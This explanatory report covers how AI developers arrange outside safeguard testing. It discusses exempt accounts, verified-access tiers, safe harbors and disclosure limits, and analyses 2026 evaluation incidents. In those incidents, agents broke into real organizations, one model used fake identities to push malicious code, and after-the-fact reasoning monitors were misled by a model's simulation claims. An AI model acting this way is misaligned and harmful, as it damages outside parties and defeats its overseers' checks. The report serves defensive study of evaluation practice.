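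Allow-listing means marking an account so that some or all abuse enforcement doesn't apply to it. The developer can turn off the classifiers for that account, or leave them on but not suspend the account when they flag something. Leaving them on is usually better for testing safeguards, because the tester still meets the same blocks as the public and the developer keeps a record of every flag. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic said that it gave some users access to models without classifier restrictions on their output. Staff vetted those users by hand, checking whether each user's organization was legitimate, whether it complied with Anthropic's policies and how well it protected information.

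A separate environment suits safeguards that are still changing, because the developer can fix a weakness between rounds without exposing the public to the weaker version. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, the two government institutes evaluated several versions of the company's jailbreak classifiers before deployment, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. But this testing, like other pre-release testing, leaves out payment checks, account history and busy human reviewers unless the developer reproduces them.

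ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports an experiment that shows how much the type of access matters. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 five attempts at each of ten multi-stage cyber challenges, under each of several levels of access to its cyber program. With ordinary access, the safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. At the lowest verified level, they blocked 46 of the 50 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. At the next level, they blocked nothing, and the model succeeded in 34 attempts (68%), about the same as its 67.6% success rate without safeguards.

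A tester with an ordinary account would have learned that the classifiers react to these tasks, but not whether the model could do them. The results come from Anthropic's own test on a fixed set of challenges, so they don't show how well the ordinary safeguards would resist someone who keeps rewording a request.

Testers often can't tell which safeguard stopped them. Longpre and colleagues point out that a missing answer may come from a filter on the prompt, a refusal by the model or a restriction in the user interface. If a developer gives contracted testers the classifier's decision alongside each answer, the testers don't have to guess, and the developer also learns which safeguard is blocking their requests.

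### Current terms for cyber work

Verified-access programs let professionals use a model for sensitive work, but do not include permission to attack the model itself. A security firm might use Claude to break into a client's network with the client's consent. It would need separate permission from Anthropic to use the same account to try to jailbreak Claude's biology safeguards.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three tiers since October 2026. They cover Mythos models from 5.1 onward, and Opus and Sonnet models from 5.5 onward.

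| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main uses | incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | authorized penetration testing, developing exploits | authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | organizations and individuals | organizations | organizations |
| Maximum users | no default limit | 75 | 25 |
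| Target time for a decision | two days | two weeks, currently longer | none |

Every tier forbids mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion and election interference. The usage policy still applies in full, and the program relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so biology questions are still restricted as before. Even permitted security work may sometimes be refused or blocked.

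An organization applying for Red Team Access must attest that it uses phishing-resistant login, controls its devices and outbound network traffic, and runs background checks. An in-house team must also confirm that someone with authority over the target systems approves each test in advance. A company that relies on outside testers can't apply on their behalf, because Anthropic requires the testing firm itself to join. A testing firm that works for clients needs an additional approval, and under the usual arrangement its clients receive finished reports but never prompt the model or see its raw output.

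Some of the rules could interrupt a test. In Claude Console, Anthropic's service for developers, an organization that exceeds its seat limit loses program access in every workspace until it is back under the limit. Every administrator counts as a seat. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

An earlier October edition of the page for Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* explains why some applicants fail. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, and considers whether someone could force an organization to hand over its access. The US government is also involved in every review for the most restricted tier. These precautions are sensible for a powerful model, but they mean a competent tester can be refused for reasons unrelated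 to skill or honesty.

OpenAI's equivalent began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later gained more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* help page listed two levels above ordinary access. Verified defenders could use GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards for tasks such as malware analysis. A more tightly controlled model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, supported authorized penetration testing and red teaming. OpenAI told customers to keep an organization or workspace solely for internal security work. Approval didn't remove every safeguard, and customers were told to contact support with the request's details if a clearly defensive task was unexpectedly blocked.

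The addendum that business customers sign with OpenAI limits the program to legitimate, defensive and authorized security work by the customer's own personnel. Customers may not share credentials with third parties and must report suspected unauthorized use immediately. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion, without a refund. The customer must also cover third parties' losses from any use of its credentials that violates the terms. The usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply to these losses, so one stolen login could ruin a small testing firm.

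Helton, a security blogger, compares checks on AI users to the ones banks run on their customers. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton complains that legitimate offensive security work falls into the high-risk category and stands out from the normal activity the checks expect. The comparison fits identity checks well. It is less certain that Anthropic's classifiers compare each user with a baseline, since the company mostly describes them as rules about content.

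### Current terms for biology

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open only to organizations. They may use OpenAI's mainline models for approved work such as vaccine development, public health and biosafety, and can apply separately for GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's most capable biology model. The terms call for misconduct reporting channels, insider-threat controls and a named person who oversees access. Organizations must notify OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or compromise. As in the cyber program, OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion.

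Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers access to Mythos 5.1, the same model as the public Fable 5.1 but with more permissive safeguards for cyber and life-sciences work. When Anthropic released the two models in September 2026, it had enrolled the first participants in partnership with the US government and planned to admit more scientists later.

A contracted biosecurity tester could compare the two versions, much as SecureBio compared its Astra variants. But the research version keeps its other safeguards, so neither version necessarily shows the model's full ability. Measuring full ability still requires a model without those safeguards, under a separate agreement.

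### How to test safeguards and enforcement together

Testing on an account exempt from enforcement doesn't show whether enforcement would catch a real attacker. If a tester takes two weeks to find a jailbreak on an account that the developer would otherwise have closed after an hour, the jailbreak may be less urgent than it looks, although an attacker could open more accounts or get the prompt from someone else. But if the tester uses an ordinary account and the developer closes it after an hour, nobody learns what the tester would have found in two weeks.

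A test can use both exempt and ordinary accounts, starting with exempt accounts that still record every flag. Once the testers have a working method, they try it from ordinary accounts, and the staff who review flags don't know which accounts belong to the test. The developer can then count how many dangerous answers each account obtained before the first block, the first human review and the suspension. These counts are more useful than knowing only whether an account was suspended, because an attacker keeps any answers collected before the suspension.

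In the second phase, testers can reuse a few dangerous questions from the first phase, or use a fixed set whose answers the developer already has, so that they add little hazardous text to the archive.

Someone at the developer should hold a sealed list of the test accounts, so that they can stop reviewers from reporting a tester to the police and can restore the accounts afterwards. The list is sealed because reviewers who know about a test may look harder than usual, but if nobody knew about it, a tester might have to explain the contract to an investigator. NIST recommends a similar arrangement for covert penetration tests, in which a trusted third party can prevent the client's staff from responding to a planned test as though it were a real attack.

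A few test accounts won't give a precise detection rate. With ten accounts, the one-sided 95% bounds are wide: the true rate could be as high as about 26% if reviewers miss them all, or as low as about 74% if they catch them all. Testers also need to vary their pace and prompts, since ten accounts that behave identically test only whether reviewers can detect one pattern of behavior. OpenAI's bio bounty covers only a small part of detection, because its condition against triggering moderation doesn't measure what a later review would find.

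### What a stolen exempt account would risk

An exempt account is valuable to a thief because it gives access to help that the developer normally blocks, and staff may be used to ignoring its alarms. If the developer has also switched off logging, it may never learn what the thief asked. An exemption should therefore cover only the tester's hazard area and project dates. A biology tester's account that asks for help with a cyberattack should still raise an alarm.

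Anthropic pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for leaked credentials and jailbreaks. Its cyber program allowed Defense Access customers to use API keys (codes that let a program connect to the model) only if the keys expired within seven days, and set 15 December 2026 as the date to end their use. A thief could still use a stolen key for up to a week, long enough to collect many answers. Red Team and Specialized workspaces in Claude Console must disable API keys entirely.

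By default, the cyber program requires Anthropic to retain customers' data so that it can monitor for misuse. For companies that don't want a supplier to hold their data, Anthropic has developed a system that stores it on the customer's own cloud infrastructure. Under that system, the customer does any human review by default. The customer's review might catch an outside thief as well as Anthropic's would, but it would be a weaker check on a testing firm whose own managers were dishonest.

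### The safe-harbor proposal

Uninvited researchers have neither an exempt account nor a contract to show a reviewer. Longpre and colleagues proposed in March 2024 that AI companies protect such researchers with two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbor is a promise not to sue people for good-faith testing that follows stated rules, and a technical safe harbor is a promise not to suspend or restrict their accounts for it.

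The group knew of suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, with Midjourney suspending researchers most often. It withheld most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. In the one case it described, an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem", and the company repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation. Lost subscriptions came to hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account was difficult because Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses. (The artist, Reid Southen, is one of the paper's co-authors.)

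This is good evidence that suspensions happened, but it doesn't reliably show how often. Longpre et al. relied partly on informal discussions with colleagues, and acknowledge that they couldn't include people who had never started such research because they feared the consequences. Their review of company policies is more reliable. They found an appeals process at only three of seven major developers: OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic and Meta had legal safe harbors for security research, but each reserved the right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

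Under the proposed legal commitment, a company would treat good-faith research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any conflicting terms of use. It would also promise not to sue under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith. The commitment would not protect researchers from criminal charges.

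The technical commitment asks companies to make reasonable efforts not to penalize researchers' accounts, to offer a transparent appeal, and to reinstate anyone they wrongly suspended. Companies also could not restrict research on the grounds that it might hurt their interests. To reduce favoritism, a company could let universities or nonprofits choose who gets access. Each institution would have its own traceable keys and would be responsible for any misuse of them.

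In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems in scope
- report vulnerabilities promptly, and keep them confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days
- avoid disrupting services or harming users
- stop if they come across someone else's private data, report it and delete their copies.

One objection to safe harbors is that bad actors would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection depends on a person's conduct, which the company or a court can examine afterwards. Anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules would lose the protection, so malicious use would be no more lawful than before.

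This works well for lawsuits, because a company has time to investigate before it sues. It works less well for suspensions, because an attacker may collect dangerous answers while the company waits for the full facts. The paper therefore suggests that researchers register their accounts, institutions, topics and dates in advance. If an account is flagged, staff check it against the register. They can suspend an unregistered account immediately. For a registered account, they check whether the violation matches the research plan and whether the researcher has followed the disclosure rules. According to the paper, this should exclude the vast majority of malicious actors. That is a guess, and the trade-offs need more empirical study, but a fake research plan would at least give the company names to investigate.

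The proposal was for independent tests of released models, but contracted testers can also use its technical half. The rules of engagement can list the testers' accounts, name someone who can restore them if they are suspended, and set a deadline in hours for doing so. The paper suggests 30 days for an appeal, but SecureBio's entire test of GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks.

### What developers and governments have adopted

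In January 2024, after reading an early draft of Longpre and colleagues' paper, OpenAI extended its safe harbor, which had covered security research, to include "model vulnerability research" and academic work on model safety. The researchers called this the closest any company had come to a full legal safe harbor, but thought its scope was still unclear. Cohere already allowed adversarial testing if users reported any forbidden output immediately, but it had no legal safe harbor.

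A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), a follow-up paper by many of the same researchers, still called for broader protection. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs bounty programs, published a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI research. It closely follows the legal half of the 2024 proposal but binds only the companies that adopt it. The verified-access programs give professionals more capable tools, but they aren't technical safe harbors, because OpenAI and Anthropic keep wide discretion to withdraw access.

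In October 2024, the Librarian of Congress rejected a proposed exemption from Section 1201 of US copyright law for research into bias in generative AI. Jonathan Weiss had petitioned for it in 2023, as part of a review that the government conducts every three years. The Copyright Office, which advised the rejection, recognized that the research was important but found too little evidence that Section 1201 was impeding it. Many of the obstacles, such as account suspensions, came from companies' terms of service, and an exemption wouldn't have removed them. The office's reasoning also suggests that ordinary prompting carries less risk under Section 1201 than some had feared.

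The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. For models that could pose large-scale risks, signatories agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access after release, including to the most capable versions on the market, the models' written reasoning and the versions with the fewest safeguards. Models that are as safe as ones already assessed are exempt.

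Signatories also promise no "legal or technical retaliation" against these evaluators for testing a model or publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in exceptional cases, such as when the findings would materially increase the risk.

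This comes closest to both halves of the 2024 proposal, but it doesn't cover everyone with an account. Each company publishes its own criteria for accepting evaluators, and the promise doesn't protect researchers the company turns down. It is also unclear whether an automatic suspension counts as retaliation if nobody at the company knew the account belonged to an evaluator. The duty to provide access is a strong reason to restore the account, but an evaluator in the middle of a test would still want the phone number of someone who can restore it that day.

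## Setting limits for models that act during a test

When a tester questions a chatbot, the worst result is a piece of text, and the tester can read it before deciding whether to go on. An AI agent, which is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task by itself, may take hundreds of steps before a person reads any of them. Its hazardous output can also be an act, such as breaking into a stranger's computer, which nobody can redact the way they could redact text.

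Rules of engagement bind the people who sign them, but in an agent test the model chooses the actions. A human penetration tester has read the list of forbidden systems and can phone the client if something looks wrong, but somebody has to put the list in a model's prompt and give the model a way to ask for help. The model may also disregard its instructions, so evaluators need technical barriers too. The usual barrier is a sandbox, which AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes as an isolated environment for testing and monitoring AI behavior.

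Between January and July 2026, agents in several contracted tests attacked real organizations. Some agents had internet access that the evaluator didn't know about, while others had access that the evaluator had provided on purpose.

### The open connection at Irregular

The security firm Irregular builds and runs cyber evaluations for AI developers. Many of these are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag". In its prompts for the exercises, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. The machines were in fact online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms. The prompts also set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

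Anthropic began searching its old transcripts on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal test, not a contracted one, had escaped a sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found three incidents, which involved six runs and three real organizations:

- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching a fictional company and attacked a real one with the same name. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data.
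- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- An internal research model couldn't reach its target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped after working out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

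The models had their usual safety training, but they ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public products. By 30 July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In August, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that the first search had missed while it was collecting material for an outside review by METR. They contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published by Anthropic, reports that the company then widened its search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the January case, the model had first tried and failed to abort its task, whereas a human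 tester in that position would have stopped work and called someone.

Occasional checks would probably have missed all six runs. Before the incidents, Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. A random 1% sample of the 141,006 transcripts would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of the six.

### Irregular's account and its critics

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the company with the matching name. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get into a company's database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They usually check that such names are free, but they missed a little-known real domain that matched this one. The model's instructions included the internal addresses where it should find the target. In most runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it went after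 the real domain. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations overall, usually after hundreds of turns.

Irregular also explains why it didn't notice. Logs from a cyber evaluation are full of attacks the client ordered, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything. The work is rushed as well, with thousands of simulations and a typical turnaround of 48 to 72 hours. In November its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that the firm hadn't configured the isolation controls for these tests and had fixed the problem the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). He also mentioned time pressure.

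Other developers had used the same firm. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had exploited a real website with the same name as a fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. The model's prompt had also stated that there was no internet access. According to EconoTimes, Meta reported that an early version of its Muse Spark 1.1 model had accessed information on an outside website and changed the site's database. The article also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google confirmed a Gemini model had reached systems at three companies in May.

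Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular would not say whether the flaw had affected clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In its later account, Irregular again gave no total and described the disclosures as one underlying issue from "a single evaluation scenario". This conflicts with Anthropic's account, in which each of the three July incidents involved a different scenario. One open connection could have caused them all, but several organizations still suffered separate break-ins.

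Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made a similar objection in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also pointed out that Irregular gives three explanations for the matching name: its staff made a mistake, the domain was too obscure to find, and new domains can appear after engineers design a test. The difference affects the remedy, because rechecking names before every run helps mainly with new domains. His most serious complaint is that the account has no dates, no named people responsible for the fixes and nothing an outsider could check.

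The Record also reported that Irregular hadn't said whether it notified the victims. Irregular does say in the account on its website that they were notified, so either the newspaper overlooked this or Irregular added it later. Irregular may also owe its clients confidentiality, and it said it had waited for them to make their own disclosures. That could explain why it left out names, but it could have given a total and a timeline without identifying anyone.

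### Deliberate internet access at AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools and work as a capable human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to break into simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

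In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities and used them to press a volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behavior began, and shut down every run within an hour. AISI found no real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases only an alert person had prevented it.

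| | Irregular's tests of Claude | AISI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | open by mistake | open on purpose |
| What the prompt told the model about the internet | there was none | not how it could or couldn't use it |
| Scope in the prompt | no limit on where to search | networks in scope and several excluded systems |
| Runs with unauthorized actions | 6 of 141,006, plus one found later | 10 of 122 |
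| How staff found out | review of old transcripts, up to seven months later | general security monitoring, within three days |

The two rates aren't comparable because Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude might have reached the internet, whereas all of AISI's agents had permission to use it. AISI's runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages and usable accounts for others working on the same task, and later agents found them. According to OpenAI, its GPT-5.6 Sol model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view. Evaluators therefore need to clean up between runs, or one agent's misbehavior can spread to the next test.

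AISI's prompt was closer to conventional rules of engagement than Anthropic's, because it had both a target list and an exclude list. But it permitted internet access without specifying what it was for. AISI meant its agents to attack only the simulated networks. A human contractor would understand that permission to download a tool doesn't extend to deceiving strangers, and AISI had assumed that models with safety training would too.

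### What Anthropic asks of outside evaluators

On 31 August 2026, Anthropic published a set of practices for every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It had paused outside cyber evaluations of those models after the incidents and resumed them with the practices in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company follows the same practices internally. The practices don't apply to customers who use a public model with its safeguards on.

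The first practice is to isolate the test by default. A cyber evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. At Irregular, everyone assumed that someone had closed the connection, and a routine check would probably have caught the mistake. If a test needs the internet, as AISI's did, Anthropic and the evaluator first work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope.

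Before the real runs, the evaluator should also have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to escape. A person should supervise closely, the internet should stay off, and the model should have instructions to stop and report if it gets out. This check guards against a model that can escape a properly closed environment. It would not have prevented the Irregular or AISI cases, because no agent broke out of a sandbox in either one.

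Evaluators should then confirm that the task has a solution. Several of the Claude models looked elsewhere when they couldn't reach their intended target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going out of bounds. Agents are persistent, and they can spend hours on an impossible task trying things nobody wanted. However, AISI found that some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so evaluators need other checks too.

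Anthropic wants every prompt to list the targets, permitted actions and network boundaries, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a misconfigured network leaves a connection open, the claim is false and gives the model a reason to treat any website it reaches as part of the simulation. The instruction would still prohibit the model from using the connection.

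Anthropic later measured how much such instructions help in a test called Siren, which it published in November 2026. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, six Claude models received routine maintenance tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, and couldn't finish some of them without leaving the sandbox. The researchers then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the prompt. One rule was to stop and report if a task required access the model didn't have. With these additions, the models crossed the boundary 68% to 96% less often.

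The newest models still crossed the written limit in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, and Mythos 5 did so in nearly a quarter. Written limits take little effort to write and are clearly worth having, but at a rate of 2%, a thousand similar runs would produce about 20 crossings. Anthropic recommends combining instructions with technical limits on files and network access, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026).

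Giving the models a tool for reporting the sandbox's flaws also reduced crossings, by between 7 and 33 percentage points. This supports including in the rules of engagement an equivalent, for the model, of the contact number on a penetration tester's authorization letter.

Evaluators should monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic continuously. The monitor needs a copy of the scope, and should alert a person and end the exercise when a run goes out of scope. Having the scope lets the monitor check whom the model is attacking and not just whether it is attacking, which helps with Irregular's problem of telling ordered attacks from forbidden ones. AISI had only general security monitoring, which raised the alarm after the agent had already approached real people.

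A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tried several monitors on the transcripts of its three July incidents. The live monitors that block actions caught the behavior reliably. But a set of monitors that review the reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led them to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A rule that ends the run whenever traffic leaves the permitted network doesn't depend on the model's statements about its situation.

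AISI drew similar lessons and promised tighter network controls, live monitoring and checks that tasks are solvable. OpenAI said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access and stop conditions. Semafor reported in August that Irregular had cut off all internet access for the models it tests. In November, Irregular was still working on a white paper about best practices.

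Anthropic said in its August announcement that it will refine the practices with its partners and is preparing companion practices for organizations with access to Mythos 5. The announcement sets no penalty for breaking the practices and doesn't specify who checks that an evaluator complies. A developer could settle both points in the service contract, for instance by requiring the evaluator to send proof of the network check before each evaluation.

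### Faulty setup or misbehaving model?

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and test environment. On this view, Claude did what the exercise asked and had a false but understandable belief about where it was. The company withdrew much of this in September. It wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. It blamed the setup and two kinds of misbehavior: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

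The strongest evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic restarted the model from points midway through its transcript and edited what it could see. When the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but carried on much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of the model, without the preceding conversation. These copies were much more likely to recognize a real system than the model had been during the incident. If the false claim in the prompt had been the whole explanation, clearer evidence should have made more difference.

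The other models fit this explanation less well. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was in scope because it was reachable and had the right name. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. So its mistake was largely about permission, and a clear scope statement might have prevented it. The internal research model stopped on its own, which Anthropic had presented in July as an encouraging sign. But it kept attacking in most reruns, so the good outcome may have been luck.

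AISI's runs are a useful check because the agents overstepped even though the prompt made no false claim about the internet. Unsanctioned actions occurred in nine of the 43 runs that used Mythos 5, one of the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 that used the other five models. This is evidence against Irregular's view that its own incident revealed nothing notable about any particular model. It is far from conclusive, because most of the actions belonged to one connected series and the runs influenced one another. Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that in October Anthropic described the behavior of Mythos 5 in AISI's test as severe.

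Anthropic has looked for the cause in training. It hypothesizes that a model that can earn rewards by cheating may learn to value finishing a task above everything else. To test this, it trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems, while Anthropic's production models didn't misbehave to the same degree. This shows that such training can produce similar behavior, but not that it did so in Mythos 5. The September assessment found no definite root cause.

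Newer models behave better in Anthropic's tests. In the Siren scenarios, Mythos 5 misused resources outside the sandbox 25.8% of the time and Mythos 5.1 did so 12.7%, while the rates for the four most recent models ranged from 0.6% to 1.6%. However, those four mentioned that they might be in a test in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older models. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) notes that Anthropic concedes such suspicion makes behavior in real settings harder to predict. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

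Outside scrutiny could help settle this. METR has agreed with Anthropic to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information. Two other METR publications from this autumn don't answer the question. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the company's August risk report. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR's November report covers how AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and is separate from the investigation. The September findings are still Anthropic's judgment of its own models, although they are more believable because they are less flattering than the first account.

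The open connection made the attacks possible, and Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the sandbox had been closed. The models' behavior determined how much damage followed. Rules of engagement should therefore make the evaluator responsible for the environment and the developer responsible for warning the evaluator about the model. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards. An evaluator who knows that a model tends to keep going despite signs of trouble has good reason to insist on stricter limits.

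### Reopening past runs when a fault appears later

Anthropic could look for old incidents because it had kept the transcripts. A smaller client whose evaluator runs the whole test may not have transcripts, and may never learn that its test used a faulty environment. A commentary in SC Media proposes covering this in the contract. It argues that incident clauses usually cover only the client's own engagement, but a fault in shared infrastructure can affect many clients.

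The evaluator would keep a dated record of each run, including the environment version, the actual network access, the targets, the model and its safeguards. It would have to notify a client of any serious fault in an environment that the client's runs had used, even if another customer's test revealed the fault. The client could then require the evaluator to check all of the client's past runs for the faulty configuration and report the result.

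Suppose an evaluator discovers in August that one version of its environment has had an open connection since January. Under the proposal, a client that used that version in March would get a list of the affected runs and could have someone read those transcripts first. An ordinary clause might leave the client uninformed, because nobody has yet connected its test with any harm.

Large developers may get this information anyway. Irregular warned OpenAI on 29 July, two days after Anthropic notified Irregular. Smaller clients have less influence and would gain more from a written right to it. The evaluator could answer their questions without revealing anything about its other customers.

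A client's right to be notified would depend on what the evaluator counts as a serious fault. An evaluator that treats several break-ins as one issue might also decide that few clients need to know. The contract could prevent some disputes by listing faults that always require notice, such as unintended internet access, a target that turns out to be real, or safeguards weaker than the parties agreed.

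A list of affected runs also doesn't show what the model did in them. That requires the transcripts, but there are good reasons to delete hazardous material early. The January incident came to light in August, so a contract that required deletion after six months would probably have destroyed the evidence. An evaluator could safely keep the run records for years because they contain no attack instructions. The full transcripts need a fixed retention period longer than seven months.

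The people whose systems the model attacked have no rights under any of these contracts. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that in October, after Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions by Claude on outside websites, the US government told AI companies to notify those affected and fix the problems. The rules of engagement should state who will warn outside victims and how quickly, because the developer and the evaluator could otherwise each leave it to the other.

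## Non-disclosure agreements and what testers may publish

A tester who wants to warn the public, a government or another company about a finding has to check the NDA first. Developers want secrecy for three reasons. Some findings would help an attacker. Others, such as an unannounced release date or a training method, would help a competitor. The rest would only embarrass the company.

A broad definition of "confidential information", like the one in OpenAI's published contract excerpts, can cover dangerous material, trade secrets, and findings that would mostly just bring the company bad publicity. Suppose a tester gets a working weapons protocol from an unreleased model, works out how OpenAI trained it, and finds that it refuses fewer dangerous requests than its predecessor. The tester needs OpenAI's written approval to publish any of these.

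These terms also don't match how dangerous a finding is very well. Under one excerpt, noncommercial research on the version of a model that OpenAI has released to everyone is not confidential, but results from other versions are. The NDA therefore covers a harmless observation about an early version but may not cover a working jailbreak for a product with millions of users, though other rules may still forbid publishing the jailbreak. An early version that OpenAI never releases can stay confidential even after the finished model is on sale.

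A clause meant only to prevent public danger would forbid testers to reveal prompts, answers or technical details that would help someone cause serious harm. It would let them publish the model's name, the broad hazard area, how serious the problem was and whether the developer fixed it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) contains a good example of such disclosure. It reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, that the jailbreak worked on the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, and that the testers wrote their own software to keep the attack going over many turns. Readers learn that the safeguards failed and roughly how much skill that took, but not enough to copy the attack.

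Some governments favor a similar approach. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to explain what a test was for and how to interpret it. According to UK AISI's summary, evaluators should withhold sensitive material such as CBRN datasets and insights into jailbreaks. The reasons given are to prevent misuse and to keep test questions out of future training data, and neither concerns a company's business or reputation.

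### What the agreements regulate

OpenAI calls its excerpts illustrative, so an individual tester's contract may differ. The right-hand column of the table shows what a clause might contain if it covered only dangers to the public.

| | OpenAI's published excerpts | A clause limited to public danger |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | confidential as part of the tester's work | confidential while they still defeat a model's safeguards |
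| Outputs | confidential if that version of the model isn't public | confidential if they would help someone cause serious harm, whatever the version |
| Findings | open to noncommercial research use, with approval | open to publication without the hazardous details |
| Developer's identity | no separate rule, but the agreement's terms are confidential | public, at the latest once the developer has fixed the problem |
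| Review before publication | OpenAI must approve in writing | the developer may object to hazardous passages, within a deadline |
| Duration | two years in one excerpt, longer for trade secrets | as long as the material is dangerous |
| Warnings to governments or other developers | no general permission; an exception for disclosures that a law or court requires | permitted through a secure channel |

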